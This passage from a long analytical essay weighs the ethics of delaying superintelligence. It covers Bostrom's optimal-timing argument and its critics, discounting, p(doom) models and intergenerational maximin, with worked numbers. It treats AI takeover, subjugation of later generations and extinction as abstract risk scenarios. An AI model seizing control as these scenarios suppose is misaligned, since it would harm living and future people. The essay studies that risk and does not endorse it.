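For these reasons Bostrom concludes that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, shortens the best delay, though he gives no figures. Whether it shortens or lengthens the delay also depends on who counts as worse off. If an 80-year-old is better off than a 20-year-old because she has already had a long life, the extra weight goes to the young, who want to wait. Bostrom discusses the view that a life is complete at about seventy and more years add little, which would make the best launch date significantly later.

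He rejects it because people associate extra years in old age with illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. Even today, very old people value their time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

This is a good answer to the objection that old people have little to gain. It doesn't settle who has the stronger claim, because Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without AI. If a launch failed, the children it killed would become the worst off, since their lives would be shorter than any old person's. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would give those children great weight, and could well prefer to wait longer than Bostrom's basic model suggests.

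### A gamble people might refuse

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the calculation ignores what people want. He expects that if the average person were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, she would find the question crazy rather than name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He has no survey to support this. His stronger point is that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

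Häggström also objects to cases in which immediate launch is best even at a 95 percent risk. In the basic model, those cases arise only if safety research achieves nothing, so they don't apply if it achieves anything. But he worries that policymakers will remember the conclusion and miss the assumptions behind it, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one point of view.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the comments under a copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he would not endorse the living-only view all things considered, but that it "may be a component in a more plausible complex view". The paper also states that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy. On consent, Bostrom replied that someone can work out the odds of an operation for a patient, even though she makes the final decision.

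That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery leaves out a difference that matters for policy. A heart patient risks only her own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's at once, including the lives of 20-year-olds who have good reason to refuse. One forum critic also complained that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this depends on counting only people alive today.

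In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of the population that dies. In response, a reader imagined a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, which is an improvement under the simplest model, yet hardly anyone would defend such a launch. Bostrom replied that the simplest model covers only the effect on life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that unequal outcomes may be bad in themselves.

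The reply is reasonable, but inequality is a problem for an ordinary launch too. Suppose that only a tenth of people received the treatments and everyone else still had 40 years left. People would have an average of 176 years left after a successful launch, and under the simplest model, a 77 percent risk of extinction would be worth taking. Nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

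### Children, and the rest of humanity

Living people also care about more than how long they themselves live. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The paper does discuss concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

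The wish for humanity to continue has no such counterweight, because almost nobody actively wants humanity to end. Including this wish can therefore only favour caution. Bostrom accepts that people have it but leaves it for a separate analysis.

Forum commenters disagreed about how strongly people want humanity to survive. One argued that falling birth rates and weak climate policy show that people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people had happy lives. Both could be right, since a person can care about humanity's survival without being willing to give up much for it.

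People alive today could greatly reduce the risk, though, by giving up a little of their life expectancy. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date for them is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent. If they gave up a tenth of their remaining life expectancy, they could wait about ten years more, and the risk would fall to 6 percent. The loss is small because life expectancy changes little around the best date. This argument for waiting gives no weight to people who do not yet exist, and requires only that living people want humanity to have a future.

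### Accepting 1 percent to save a year

Another objection concerns what would happen if people always reasoned this way. About 0.75 percent of living people die each year, so someone who counts only them should accept a nearly 1 percent risk of extinction to end ageing a year sooner. A society that took a 1 percent risk every year would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, so it would probably wipe itself out through choices that each looked good for the people alive at the time. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify any desperate attempt at immortality, and if they had acted on it, we might not be here.

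Defenders of the living-only view reply that superintelligence is a single gamble. If it succeeds, people stop dying of old age and have no reason to take the next 1 percent risk. Anyone who wants as many people alive today as possible to live to 1,000 would spend heavily on safety before taking the gamble, and would not keep repeating it.

The reply works if a single launch ends both ageing and the danger, but it fails if companies keep releasing stronger systems, each with its own risk and promised cures, which is closer to how frontier AI has developed so far. In that case, people alive today would have to add up the risks of the whole series before accepting the first release.

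### Protecting the living without ending ageing

Concern for living people can also lead to much more caution. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17 percent over a century. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

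Shulman and Thornley propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine development, better detection of new diseases and research on AI safety. They assume that these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The measures are therefore worth their cost even if only those Americans count.

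The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley support only with their judgement that it is a low bar. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

Their argument supports spending on safety more directly than it supports slowing AI. They expect AI safety and governance to need perhaps $10 billion of the $400 billion. They mention paying researchers to stop working on dangerous technologies, but as an example of what a government might do if it cared overwhelmingly about future generations. They also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of new cures.

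These calculations support such different levels of caution because they treat life extension differently. Shulman and Thornley's measures cost money, and if they succeed, people live out lives of normal length. Bostrom counts lives lost to delay, because he assumes that superintelligence would prevent almost all the deaths that occur in the meantime. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a one-year delay meant losing all of them, the cost at $7 million a life would be $21 trillion, more than 16 times the undiscounted benefit of Shulman and Thornley's whole programme. If AI's only effect on mortality were to cure cancer, the cost would be about $4 trillion. If AI made people richer without helping them live longer, they would lose only income during a delay.

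The exact figure of 1,400 years matters less than it seems. If people could expect only 140 years of life after a launch, Bostrom's formula would still put the acceptable risk at 14 percent when safety improves by 10 percent a year. If AI prevented only a fifth of all deaths, the acceptable risk would be about 4 percent. The result depends mainly on the assumptions that superintelligence would make the death rate collapse and that nothing short of it could.

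Bostrom agrees that other medical progress would change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years for a safe launch with a smaller risk of dying than they now face in waiting ten. In one of his scenarios with an 80 percent starting risk, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if mortality falls to a 20-year-old's level before the launch. He does not estimate how likely such progress is. Weaker or more specialised AI might well bring some of it, and each death prevented would make slowing frontier AI less harmful to the people who now have most to lose from a slowdown.

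## How much do people not yet born add to the case?

If only living people count, long delays to frontier AI are hard to defend, because so many people would die waiting. Counting everyone who could live later adds far more lives to the calculation. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a utilitarian who counts all possible people should put safety far ahead of speed. Two decades later, he worked out the best launch date for living people.

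### A sliver of the future or all of it

The paper begins with an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling them. If computers can run conscious minds, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

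A delay would lose far less of the future than extinction, which would lose all of it. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally good. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value, while a one-percentage-point risk of extinction loses a hundredth in expectation, equivalent to ten million years. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, and that utilitarians should therefore make the risk as small as they can.

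Even if humanity could expect only 10,000 more years and never settled other galaxies, a one-year delay in AI would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the first month of delay cuts it in Gan's milder scenario. But a large future also makes mistakes worse. If a slowdown raised the risk slightly, for example by giving the lead to a less careful country, a utilitarian would have an equally strong reason to oppose it.

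This reasoning rests on the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of possible people even if our choice decides whether they exist. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone, an example David Thorstad retells in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Parfit thought the second war many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. If we count only people already alive, the second war is worse only because it also kills the remaining 1 percent.

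### The non-identity problem

On a person-affecting view, how good an outcome is depends on how it affects people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. If humanity went extinct in 2035, everyone alive would lose the rest of their life, but nobody would be worse off in 2150, because nobody would exist then. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease.

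Strict versions of the view face a problem even if humanity survives. Who you are depends on which egg and sperm you came from, so parents who conceive a month later have a different child. Any large policy affects who has children and when, so slowing AI would lead to an almost entirely different set of people being alive a century later.

Suppose companies race ahead and lose control of AI, and the people of 2150 live poor and powerless lives that are still worth living. The race didn't make them worse off, because other people would have lived instead if the companies had slowed down. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Bostrom accepts that, because of it, a person-affecting view gives almost no reason to care how our choices affect people born later, except those who already exist as embryos or fetuses.

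Most people find that hard to believe, because they think it would be wrong to leave a ruined world to whoever comes next. One way to keep this view is to compare how well people would live under each choice, without asking whether they are the same people. If roughly as many people will exist either way, it is better that they live well. That gives the people of 2150 a claim against a generation that lost control of AI, but it doesn't cover extinction, because then one choice leaves no people to compare.

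Many people also believe that creating a miserable life is bad, but that failing to create a happy one is not. They have a strong reason to prevent an AI takeover that would make later people suffer. But their concern for later people, however great, gives them no reason to prevent a painless extinction, which they can regard as bad only for those it kills. For them, the unborn add to the case for slowing AI mainly because AI might take control and treat people badly for centuries.

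The impersonal view avoids these puzzles but has an unwelcome consequence. If adding a happy person always makes the world better, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Someone who finds it unacceptable has a reason to doubt the calculations that rate extinction as astronomically bad, but can still believe that future people count for something.

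### What impatience does to the future

A person can count everyone who might ever live and still give less weight to those who live later. With a pure time preference of ρ per year, an endless future in which every year is as good as the present is worth 1/ρ years of present welfare. The table shows how much this discounting matters. Its last column uses Jones's most extreme case with γ = 2, in which infinite wealth raises yearly welfare from 6 units to 7.

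| Pure time preference ρ | Worth of an endless steady future | Worth of one percentage point less risk | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 10 weeks | 0.7 points |
| 2% | 50 years | 6 months | 0.3 points |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year | 0.14 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.014 points |

In Jones's simple stopping rule, ρ cancelled out because the gains and losses were both permanent, but the loss from a delay happens only once. A year's delay loses one unit of welfare, but if it lowers the risk by Δ, it saves 7Δ units in every later year, worth 7Δ/ρ in total. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if Δ is larger than ρ/7. Someone with a ρ of 0.1 percent should accept a delay that lowers the risk by only a twentieth of what someone with a ρ of 2 percent would require.

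If Gan's estimates are roughly right, the risk reduction from the first months of a slowdown exceeds every figure in the last column, and even very impatient people should want those months. Time preference matters for less productive delays, such as those that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point a year. The column also omits the deaths of people waiting for a cure, and including them would raise all four figures.

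Most utilitarians think it is unfair to discount welfare just because it comes later. Pain in 2150 will hurt as much as pain today, and nobody chooses when to be born. The usual defence of discounting is that people may favour those close to them, as parents favour their own children, but that kind of partiality doesn't fit a constant yearly rate. At 1 percent, welfare loses half its weight every 70 years, so people in 2370 count for half as much as people in 2300. A woman alive today may care more about her grandchildren than about either group, but she is no closer to the people of 2300 than to those of 2370.

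Economists also point out that people are impatient, and argue that a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. That is a fair reason not to force very large sacrifices on voters, but a weaker reason to ignore a danger to future people, who cannot vote.

### How much risk would a patient planner take?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for AI that can do every economically valuable job. They suppose that if such an AI took over all major decisions and served people well, consumption might grow by 30 percent a year, compared with 1.75 percent otherwise. If it had the wrong goals, everyone would die immediately. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner should accept.

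| Curvature γ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts more risk, because she gives more weight to the wealth that AI would bring later. Their figures show this only when γ is 1. When γ is 1.5 or 2, patience generally lowers the acceptable risk. At those values, welfare has a ceiling, and ordinary growth would bring people close to it within a few centuries. AI would only get them there sooner, and the time saved seems short to a patient planner.

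The tiny percentages in the lower rows depend on the model's welfare scale, which sets welfare to zero at some minimum level of consumption. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, people that rich already enjoy 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of wealth could justify even a half-percent risk. Jones based his scale on what Americans pay for safety, which puts them at 75 percent of the maximum for the same γ. Using his scale in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to about 16 percent when ρ is 3 percent, and from 0.08 to about 4 percent when ρ is 0.2 percent. A more patient planner still accepts less risk, but it is not true that any sensible planner would refuse a risk above 0.3 percent.

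A second calculation shows the effect of discounting more clearly. Suppose AI would certainly make people rich and certainly kill everyone on a known date. With γ at 1.5 and the original scale, a planner with a ρ of 5 percent would accept this if the date were at least 118 years away. At 3 percent, the minimum is 196 years, and at 0.2 percent it is 3,567 years. The 5 percent planner's choice seems hard to justify to the people alive in year 118.

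These calculations are based on the average person's welfare and leave out the number of people. If the planner counts every person and the population grows at a steady rate, she should subtract that rate from ρ. With 1 percent population growth, a ρ of 3 percent works like 2 percent. As in Jones's work, the limits apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever, so they are little help in judging a year's delay.

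### Discounting without impatience

Later people can also count for less because they may never exist. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, treat all generations equally but still discount the future, because a generation's welfare counts only if humanity survives long enough for it to exist. They assume that humanity has at least a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that global warming raises that chance. They then compare carrying on as usual with limiting warming to 3°C or 2°C.

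In one test they leave out all climate damage except the added risk of extinction, so that apart from reducing that risk, cutting emissions only makes people poorer. With γ set to 2, a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, still prefers the 3°C limit to carrying on as usual if each degree of warming adds one in ten million to the yearly chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, they find that the calculation must cover about 10,000 years to capture this result, and a shorter one can wrongly favour doing nothing.

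Views about population size can reverse the choice of climate policy. Suppose each degree of warming adds one in a million to the yearly risk, and the model includes ordinary climate damage. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per person, prefers no climate policy if she is strongly averse to inequality, because the people who would pay for it are poorer than their descendants. But if she gives population size even a tenth of the weight that a total utilitarian gives it, she prefers the strictest limit.

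Inequality aversion usually weakens the case for sacrifice for the same reason, which is that the present generation is poorer than later ones. Yet Méjean and colleagues find cases where increasing it further makes the preferred policy stricter again. Greater aversion reduces the value of adding rich people to the future, but it also reduces the measured cost of the policy, and sometimes the cost falls faster. Someone deciding about AI therefore can't infer from a dislike of inequality alone that the present generation shouldn't sacrifice for later ones. It matters more whether she thinks it good that those generations exist.

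A planner who dislikes catastrophe can end up discounting future welfare even if she treats every generation alike and extinction is very unlikely. Suppose she values a history of T years at 1 − e^(−kT), so that each additional year adds less than the one before. This makes her especially keen to avoid a very short history. People who live early appear in every possible history, including the short ones, where extra welfare matters most to her, while people who live late appear only in histories that have already lasted a long time. If the yearly chance of extinction is h, the weight she gives to people's welfare falls at a rate of h + k a year. With k at 1 percent and h at 0.001 percent, nearly all the discounting comes from her dislike of catastrophe.

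Such a planner would work hard to prevent an extinction in the next few decades. But she also sets a limit on the value of any future, even an infinite one, so Bostrom's enormous numbers would have little effect on her decisions.

### How long is the future at stake?

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that greater danger to humanity often makes safety less valuable to later generations. People who warn about AI often believe that the danger is great, and assume that this makes safety more valuable. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is equally good and carries the same risk r, so the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. That is nearly 1,000 centuries if r is 0.1 percent, but only four if r is 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years of human life if r is 0.2 percent, but only half a year if r is 20 percent, because at that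 level of risk the survivors of this century would probably not last long anyway.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth about 40 years. So the reduction has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and a very safe one follows.

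Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this will happen. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser is vague. He also objects that in an early version of Aschenbrenner's growth model the danger comes from consumption, when most of it comes from technology. In the later version, written with Trammell, the danger comes from technology, which answers part of that complaint.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, but that possibility is crucial for frontier AI. If a safe superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, launching one successfully makes a very long future possible, so each percentage point of risk matters a great deal. If every new model brings another risk, one slowdown does much less for later people, who would gain more from rules that stay in force. In Thorstad's model, cutting the risk by 90 percent in every century adds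 the value of 45 centuries, even when the risk starts at 20 percent per century.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the yearly risk may be far below 0.1 percent. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks 0.1 percent is at least ten times too high. Uncertainty about the risk also lengthens the expected future. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 percent, humanity can expect either 1,000 or 10,000 years, which averages to 5,500. A known yearly risk of 0.018 percent would give the same expected future.

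Thorstad (2024) argues in a later article, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that common errors have inflated the value of preventing extinction, and that correcting them may threaten the whole case. He may well be right to reject the claim that safety matters astronomically more than fighting poverty, but the case for a slowdown requires a much weaker claim. Even with a permanent risk of 20 percent a century, reducing risk now by one percentage point is worth five years of everyone's welfare, several times the loss from a year's delay in the table above.

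### If AI systems took our place

Bostrom's argument assumes that extinction ends everything of value. Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that this is true of an asteroid but not of AI. An asteroid would leave a nearly lifeless planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would still exist, and could build a civilisation and spread through space. If their lives matter, most of the future's astronomical value would survive. Society would then have to weigh the remaining loss, the deaths of eight billion people, against the lives that AI could save.

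On those terms, Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He expects the ten-year delay to lead to nearly a billion deaths that AI could have prevented. At current death rates, the figure is closer to 620 million, even if AI could prevent every death. His conclusion holds with either number, because lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save only 80 million living people in expectation.

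The obvious reply is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case nobody would enjoy the civilisation they built. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should matter. Nobody can settle this yet, but uncertainty alone only slightly weakens the argument for safety. If an AI civilisation has a 50 percent chance of being as good as a human one and a 50 percent chance of being worthless, a takeover would destroy half the expected value of the future. A one-percentage-point fall in takeover risk would then justify a delay of five million years rather than ten million.

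People who favour speed answer that AI systems' lives could be better than ours as well as worse. If the two possibilities balance, an impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer human descendants, and only the deaths of living people count against a takeover. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends a slowdown by citing 10^23 future lives. She may simply want humanity to continue, with its families, languages and unfinished projects, and many people who aren't utilitarians would agree. But that number comes from counting all happy lives equally, so she can't use it to support a preference for human ones.

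Utilitarians who give human welfare no special weight still have a reason to slow down. AI systems that seized power by accident might feel nothing, or might suffer on an enormous scale. With more time, people could learn which systems are conscious and what makes their lives go well. They could still choose to create conscious successors with good lives later, but nobody could reverse a takeover. The argument only works if somebody does that research, because teaching AI to follow instructions wouldn't tell us whether it can be happy.

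### Can anyone foresee effects that far ahead?

Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over millions of years, since experts disagree about what a housing law will do in twenty years. He thinks people who want to delay AI must show that delay would put the world on a permanently better path.

One long-term effect of extinction is easy to predict, because if humanity dies out in 2040, there will certainly be no people in 2400. A commenter on Barnett's essay drew a comparison with evolution, in which someone who saw the first humans coming five million years ago could not have predicted much about chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate them. Nobody can foresee how long humanity would last if it survived, or how well people would live. That uncertainty is a good reason to reduce the value assigned to the far future, as Thorstad's models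 do. It would be a reason to ignore the far future only if good and bad outcomes were equally likely, and Bostrom simply assumes that most future lives would be worth living.

The doubt is stronger when applied to the slowdown itself, which helps later people only if it lowers the total risk. Barnett thinks a slowdown would barely lower it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through use. Another reader replied that people find it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very fast, so learning from use can be a reason for a moderate pace.

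### How much could later people ask of us?

If cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, almost any sacrifice looks justified. By Bostrom's arithmetic, living people should halve their welfare for 50 years to lower the risk of extinction by one in 40 million. Growiec and Prettner find that even with a γ of 1 and a ρ of 3 percent, a planner should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk. Consumption in their model grows so fast that seven years of growth make up the loss, which makes the sacrifice less harsh than it sounds, but people alive today couldn't recover nearly as quickly.

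Discounting would limit these demands, but only by making later people matter less. A better reply is that morality doesn't always require people to do whatever would be best. Parents may spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere, and a generation may keep a decent life for itself. That permission would hardly excuse a generation from a slowdown that cost everyone 1 percent of their income for two years. It is much harder to demand a slowdown that would postpone a cure, because that would require a patient to give up her life for people who may never exist.

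The utilitarian argument also doesn't call for endless delay, since waiting has dangers of its own. In the earlier example, waiting 23 years was best for humanity, but not waiting was best for living people. About 1.4 billion people would die during that wait at current death rates. Raising the chance of survival from 90 to almost 97 percent would save at most 560 million living people on average, so if AI could have saved everyone who died during the wait, the living would suffer a net loss of more than 800 million lives. The case for so long a wait would therefore rest on the benefit to people not yet born. A delay of a few months that lowered the risk as fast as Gan estimates would not require such a loss.

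## Does maximin across generations justify slowing?

A utilitarian who counts all possible people can ask the living for enormous sacrifices, because so many people might come later. Maximin instead compares histories by the welfare of the worst-off generation in each, so a trillion happy descendants can't outweigh one generation that lives badly. If AI makes later people rich, the worst-off generation is the one alive today, and maximin is a reason to spare it the burdens of a slowdown. But a catastrophe could make a later generation the worst off.

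### The rule

Let u₁ be the welfare of the generation alive now, u₂ the welfare of the next, and so on, treating each generation as one average person. Maximin gives the whole history the value

W = inf {u₁, u₂, u₃, ...}

Here inf means the greatest lower bound, which is the smallest number in the list if there is one. One history is better than another if its W is higher. Economists often call the rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, thinks this label is unfair to Rawls, who rejected maximin between generations and proposed a separate savings principle.

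Roemer (2009), in *The ethics of distribution in a warming planet*, defends maximin on the ground that nobody chooses when to be born, so no generation should be better off than another unless the difference leaves the worst-off generation no worse off. Such gains are common. The inventors of the steam engine, for example, were working for their own benefit, and later generations benefited too. So maximin allows growth as long as a poorer generation doesn't have to make sacrifices for it.

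### Why the first generation need not save

Suppose living people have 10 units of welfare and their successors will also have 10. If the living save, they drop to 9 and their successors rise to 12. Total welfare goes up, but the minimum falls from 10 to 9, so under maximin they should save nothing. The economist Jan Tinbergen hinted at this result in 1960, according to HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*. In Robert Solow's 1974 application of maximin to saving, the first generation invests only enough to keep capital per worker constant as the population grows.

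A poor society that followed maximin across generations would stay poor. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007) point out in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* that Rawls objected to maximin between generations for this reason.

Maximin requires much more of living people if their successors would otherwise be poorer than they are. Solow also studied an economy that depends on a resource that will run out, such as oil, where maximin requires keeping consumption constant. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long note that such an economy may be able to do this forever by building up other capital, whereas a utilitarian with any positive discount rate would let consumption fall toward zero.

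If frontier AI succeeds, later people will be much richer. At 10 percent growth a year, the figure Jones used, people would consume about 117 times as much in 50 years as they do today, compared with 2.7 times at 2 percent growth. Living people would then be the poorest generation, so under maximin no benefit to their descendants could make up for a slowdown that hurt them by postponing medicines or higher wages. Maximin would even let living people run down their factories and roads until their successors were no better off than they were.

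But later people won't necessarily be richer. Roemer makes this point about climate policy, where economists often assume that they will be and discount their interests accordingly. Whether they will be richer depends on what living people decide to do and, with AI, also on whether humanity survives and stays in control.

### Who is worst off after a catastrophe?

People killed in an extinction are clearly badly off, and so are those born later into a ruined or subjugated world. But people who never exist because of an extinction have no lives that could go badly.

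An analyst can include people who never exist by scoring non-existence as zero. Roemer similarly writes the time after an extinction as an endless row of zeros. But when he applies maximin to a humanity that may die out, he takes the minimum only over generations that have lived.

There is a good reason to leave non-existence out of maximin rather than score it as zero. Humanity will almost certainly die out eventually, so if the zeros counted, every history would have a minimum of zero, and maximin couldn't distinguish a happy history from a miserable one. Counting zeros only within the next thousand years would make the answer depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Scoring non-existence as zero also implies that a couple who stop at two children have left a third in the worst position of all.

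### A worked example

Suppose the first generation gets 10 units of welfare if companies develop AI at full speed and 9.4 if they slow down. The next generation gets 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 10 percent chance of happening at full speed and a 2 percent chance with the slowdown.

Suppose first that the catastrophe is extinction, which cuts the first generation's welfare to 6 because many of its members die early. At full speed, that generation can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. With the slowdown, it can expect 0.98 × 9.4 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.33. If maximin leaves out people who never exist, it favours full speed. The later generation's welfare of 100 makes no difference to this result, and adding a million more generations at 100 wouldn't change it.

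Now suppose that AI takes control after the first generation has lived out its life, and leaves later people with a welfare of 1. One way to apply maximin is to find the welfare of the worst-off generation in each outcome and then average over the outcomes. This gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 at full speed and 0.98 × 9.4 + 0.02 × 1 = 9.23 with the slowdown, so it favors slowing. The other way is to average each generation's welfare over the outcomes and then find the lowest average. The later generation averages about 90 at full speed and 98 with the slowdown, so the first generation is still the worst off. Its welfare is 10 at full speed and 9.4 with the slowdown, so this method favors full speed.

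| Catastrophe | What maximin compares | Full speed | Slowed | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Lowest generational expectation | 9.6 | 9.33 | Full speed |
| Extinction, with non-existence scored as zero | Expected minimum | 9.0 | 9.21 | Slowing |
| Subjugation | Expected minimum | 9.1 | 9.23 | Slowing |
| Subjugation | Lowest generational expectation | 10 | 9.4 | Full speed |
| Subjugation | Worst outcome alone | 1 | 1 | Tie |

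For subjugation, the expected minimum seems the better measure. Because of the non-identity problem, mostly different people would be born in the two worlds. Giving the later generation an expected welfare of 90 therefore wrongly treats each member as having a 90 percent chance of a wonderful life. A high average across the two worlds would be no comfort to those living with a welfare of 1. But people alive today do face both outcomes of the gamble, so their expected welfare matters to them.

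The two plans tie in the last row because the comparison ignores probabilities and the worst outcome is equally bad under both. The usual tie-breaker, as Spiegel describes it, is to compare the next worst-off. Here that would favour full speed, by 10 to 9.4, even though full speed makes subjugation five times as likely. Whether a society should plan for its worst case at all is a separate question about uncertainty.

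The result for extinction also depends on treating everyone alive as one person with average welfare. The 6 is an average across old people who have had nearly complete lives and infants who have barely lived. If children born shortly before the disaster count as a separate generation and die with a welfare of 1, the expected minimum is again 9.1 at full speed and 9.23 with the slowdown. Bostrom's conclusion that priority for the worse off favours an earlier launch similarly depends on whether the young or the old count as worse off. Dividing people up further makes maximin useless, because some babies die within days under any policy, so every plan would have the same minimum.

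### When no policy can change the risk

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2010), in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, ask what maximin recommends if humanity has a fixed chance p of dying out at each date, with one generation living at each date. If it lasts for T generations, the value of its history is the lowest welfare among those T. A planner who follows maximin therefore maximises

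p × [u₁ + (1 − p) × min{u₁, u₂} + (1 − p)² × min{u₁, u₂, u₃} + ...]

Under the same risk, a utilitarian weights each generation's welfare by its chance of existing, as Méjean and colleagues do. For generation t, that chance is (1 − p)^(t − 1). Llavador and colleagues consider this the best justification for discounting later welfare.

They first imagine a society that lives off a fixed stock of goods and can produce nothing more. Both planners then divide the stock in the same way, giving less to later generations because those generations are less likely to exist. When welfare falls over time, the latest generation always has the lowest welfare so far, so the two formulas rank such plans identically. For example, if p is 10 percent and welfare is the square root of consumption, both planners give the first generation 19 percent of the stock and each later generation 19 percent less than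 the one before.

The planners can disagree once society can produce goods and educate its children. In this second model, a unit of skilled labour spent on teaching produces ξ units of skilled labour in the next generation. Llavador and colleagues put ξ at about 20, because roughly 5 percent of the workforce teaches. If (1 − p) × ξ is greater than 1, the utilitarian's total can grow without limit. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving a 25-year generation, 1 − p, is 0.975, so the product is 19.5.

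In such a productive economy, the maximin planner gives every generation the same welfare, as she would if extinction were impossible. She never plans for welfare to rise, because making a later generation better off than an earlier one doesn't raise the minimum. She also doesn't need to let it fall, because the economy is productive enough to provide for generations that may never exist. Llavador and colleagues prove this for economies that start with a particular ratio of capital to skills, and conjecture that it holds for others.

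Utilitarians have trouble choosing in this case because many plans have infinite total utility. Under a common method for comparing such plans, one with faster long-run growth is better, however little it leaves for the first generations. Roemer says the most desirable plans would "almost starve" those generations. He and his coauthors prefer maximin because it protects people alive now from such sacrifices.

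For AI policy, this result means that a government can't use a small risk of extinction to justify leaving later people less. In *Intergenerational and international equity in a warming planet*, Roemer (2011) extends the argument to a model with climate change and finds that it holds if the yearly risk of extinction is below 0.24 percent. That is about 6 percent per generation, so a 2 percent risk per generation would meet the condition, but a 10 percent risk would not.

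But the result doesn't show whether a government should pay to reduce the risk, because no policy in these models can change it. Llavador and colleagues acknowledge that maximin would have serious problems if policy could. For example, it ranks four equally happy generations above the same four followed by a slightly less happy fifth, because the fifth lowers the minimum.

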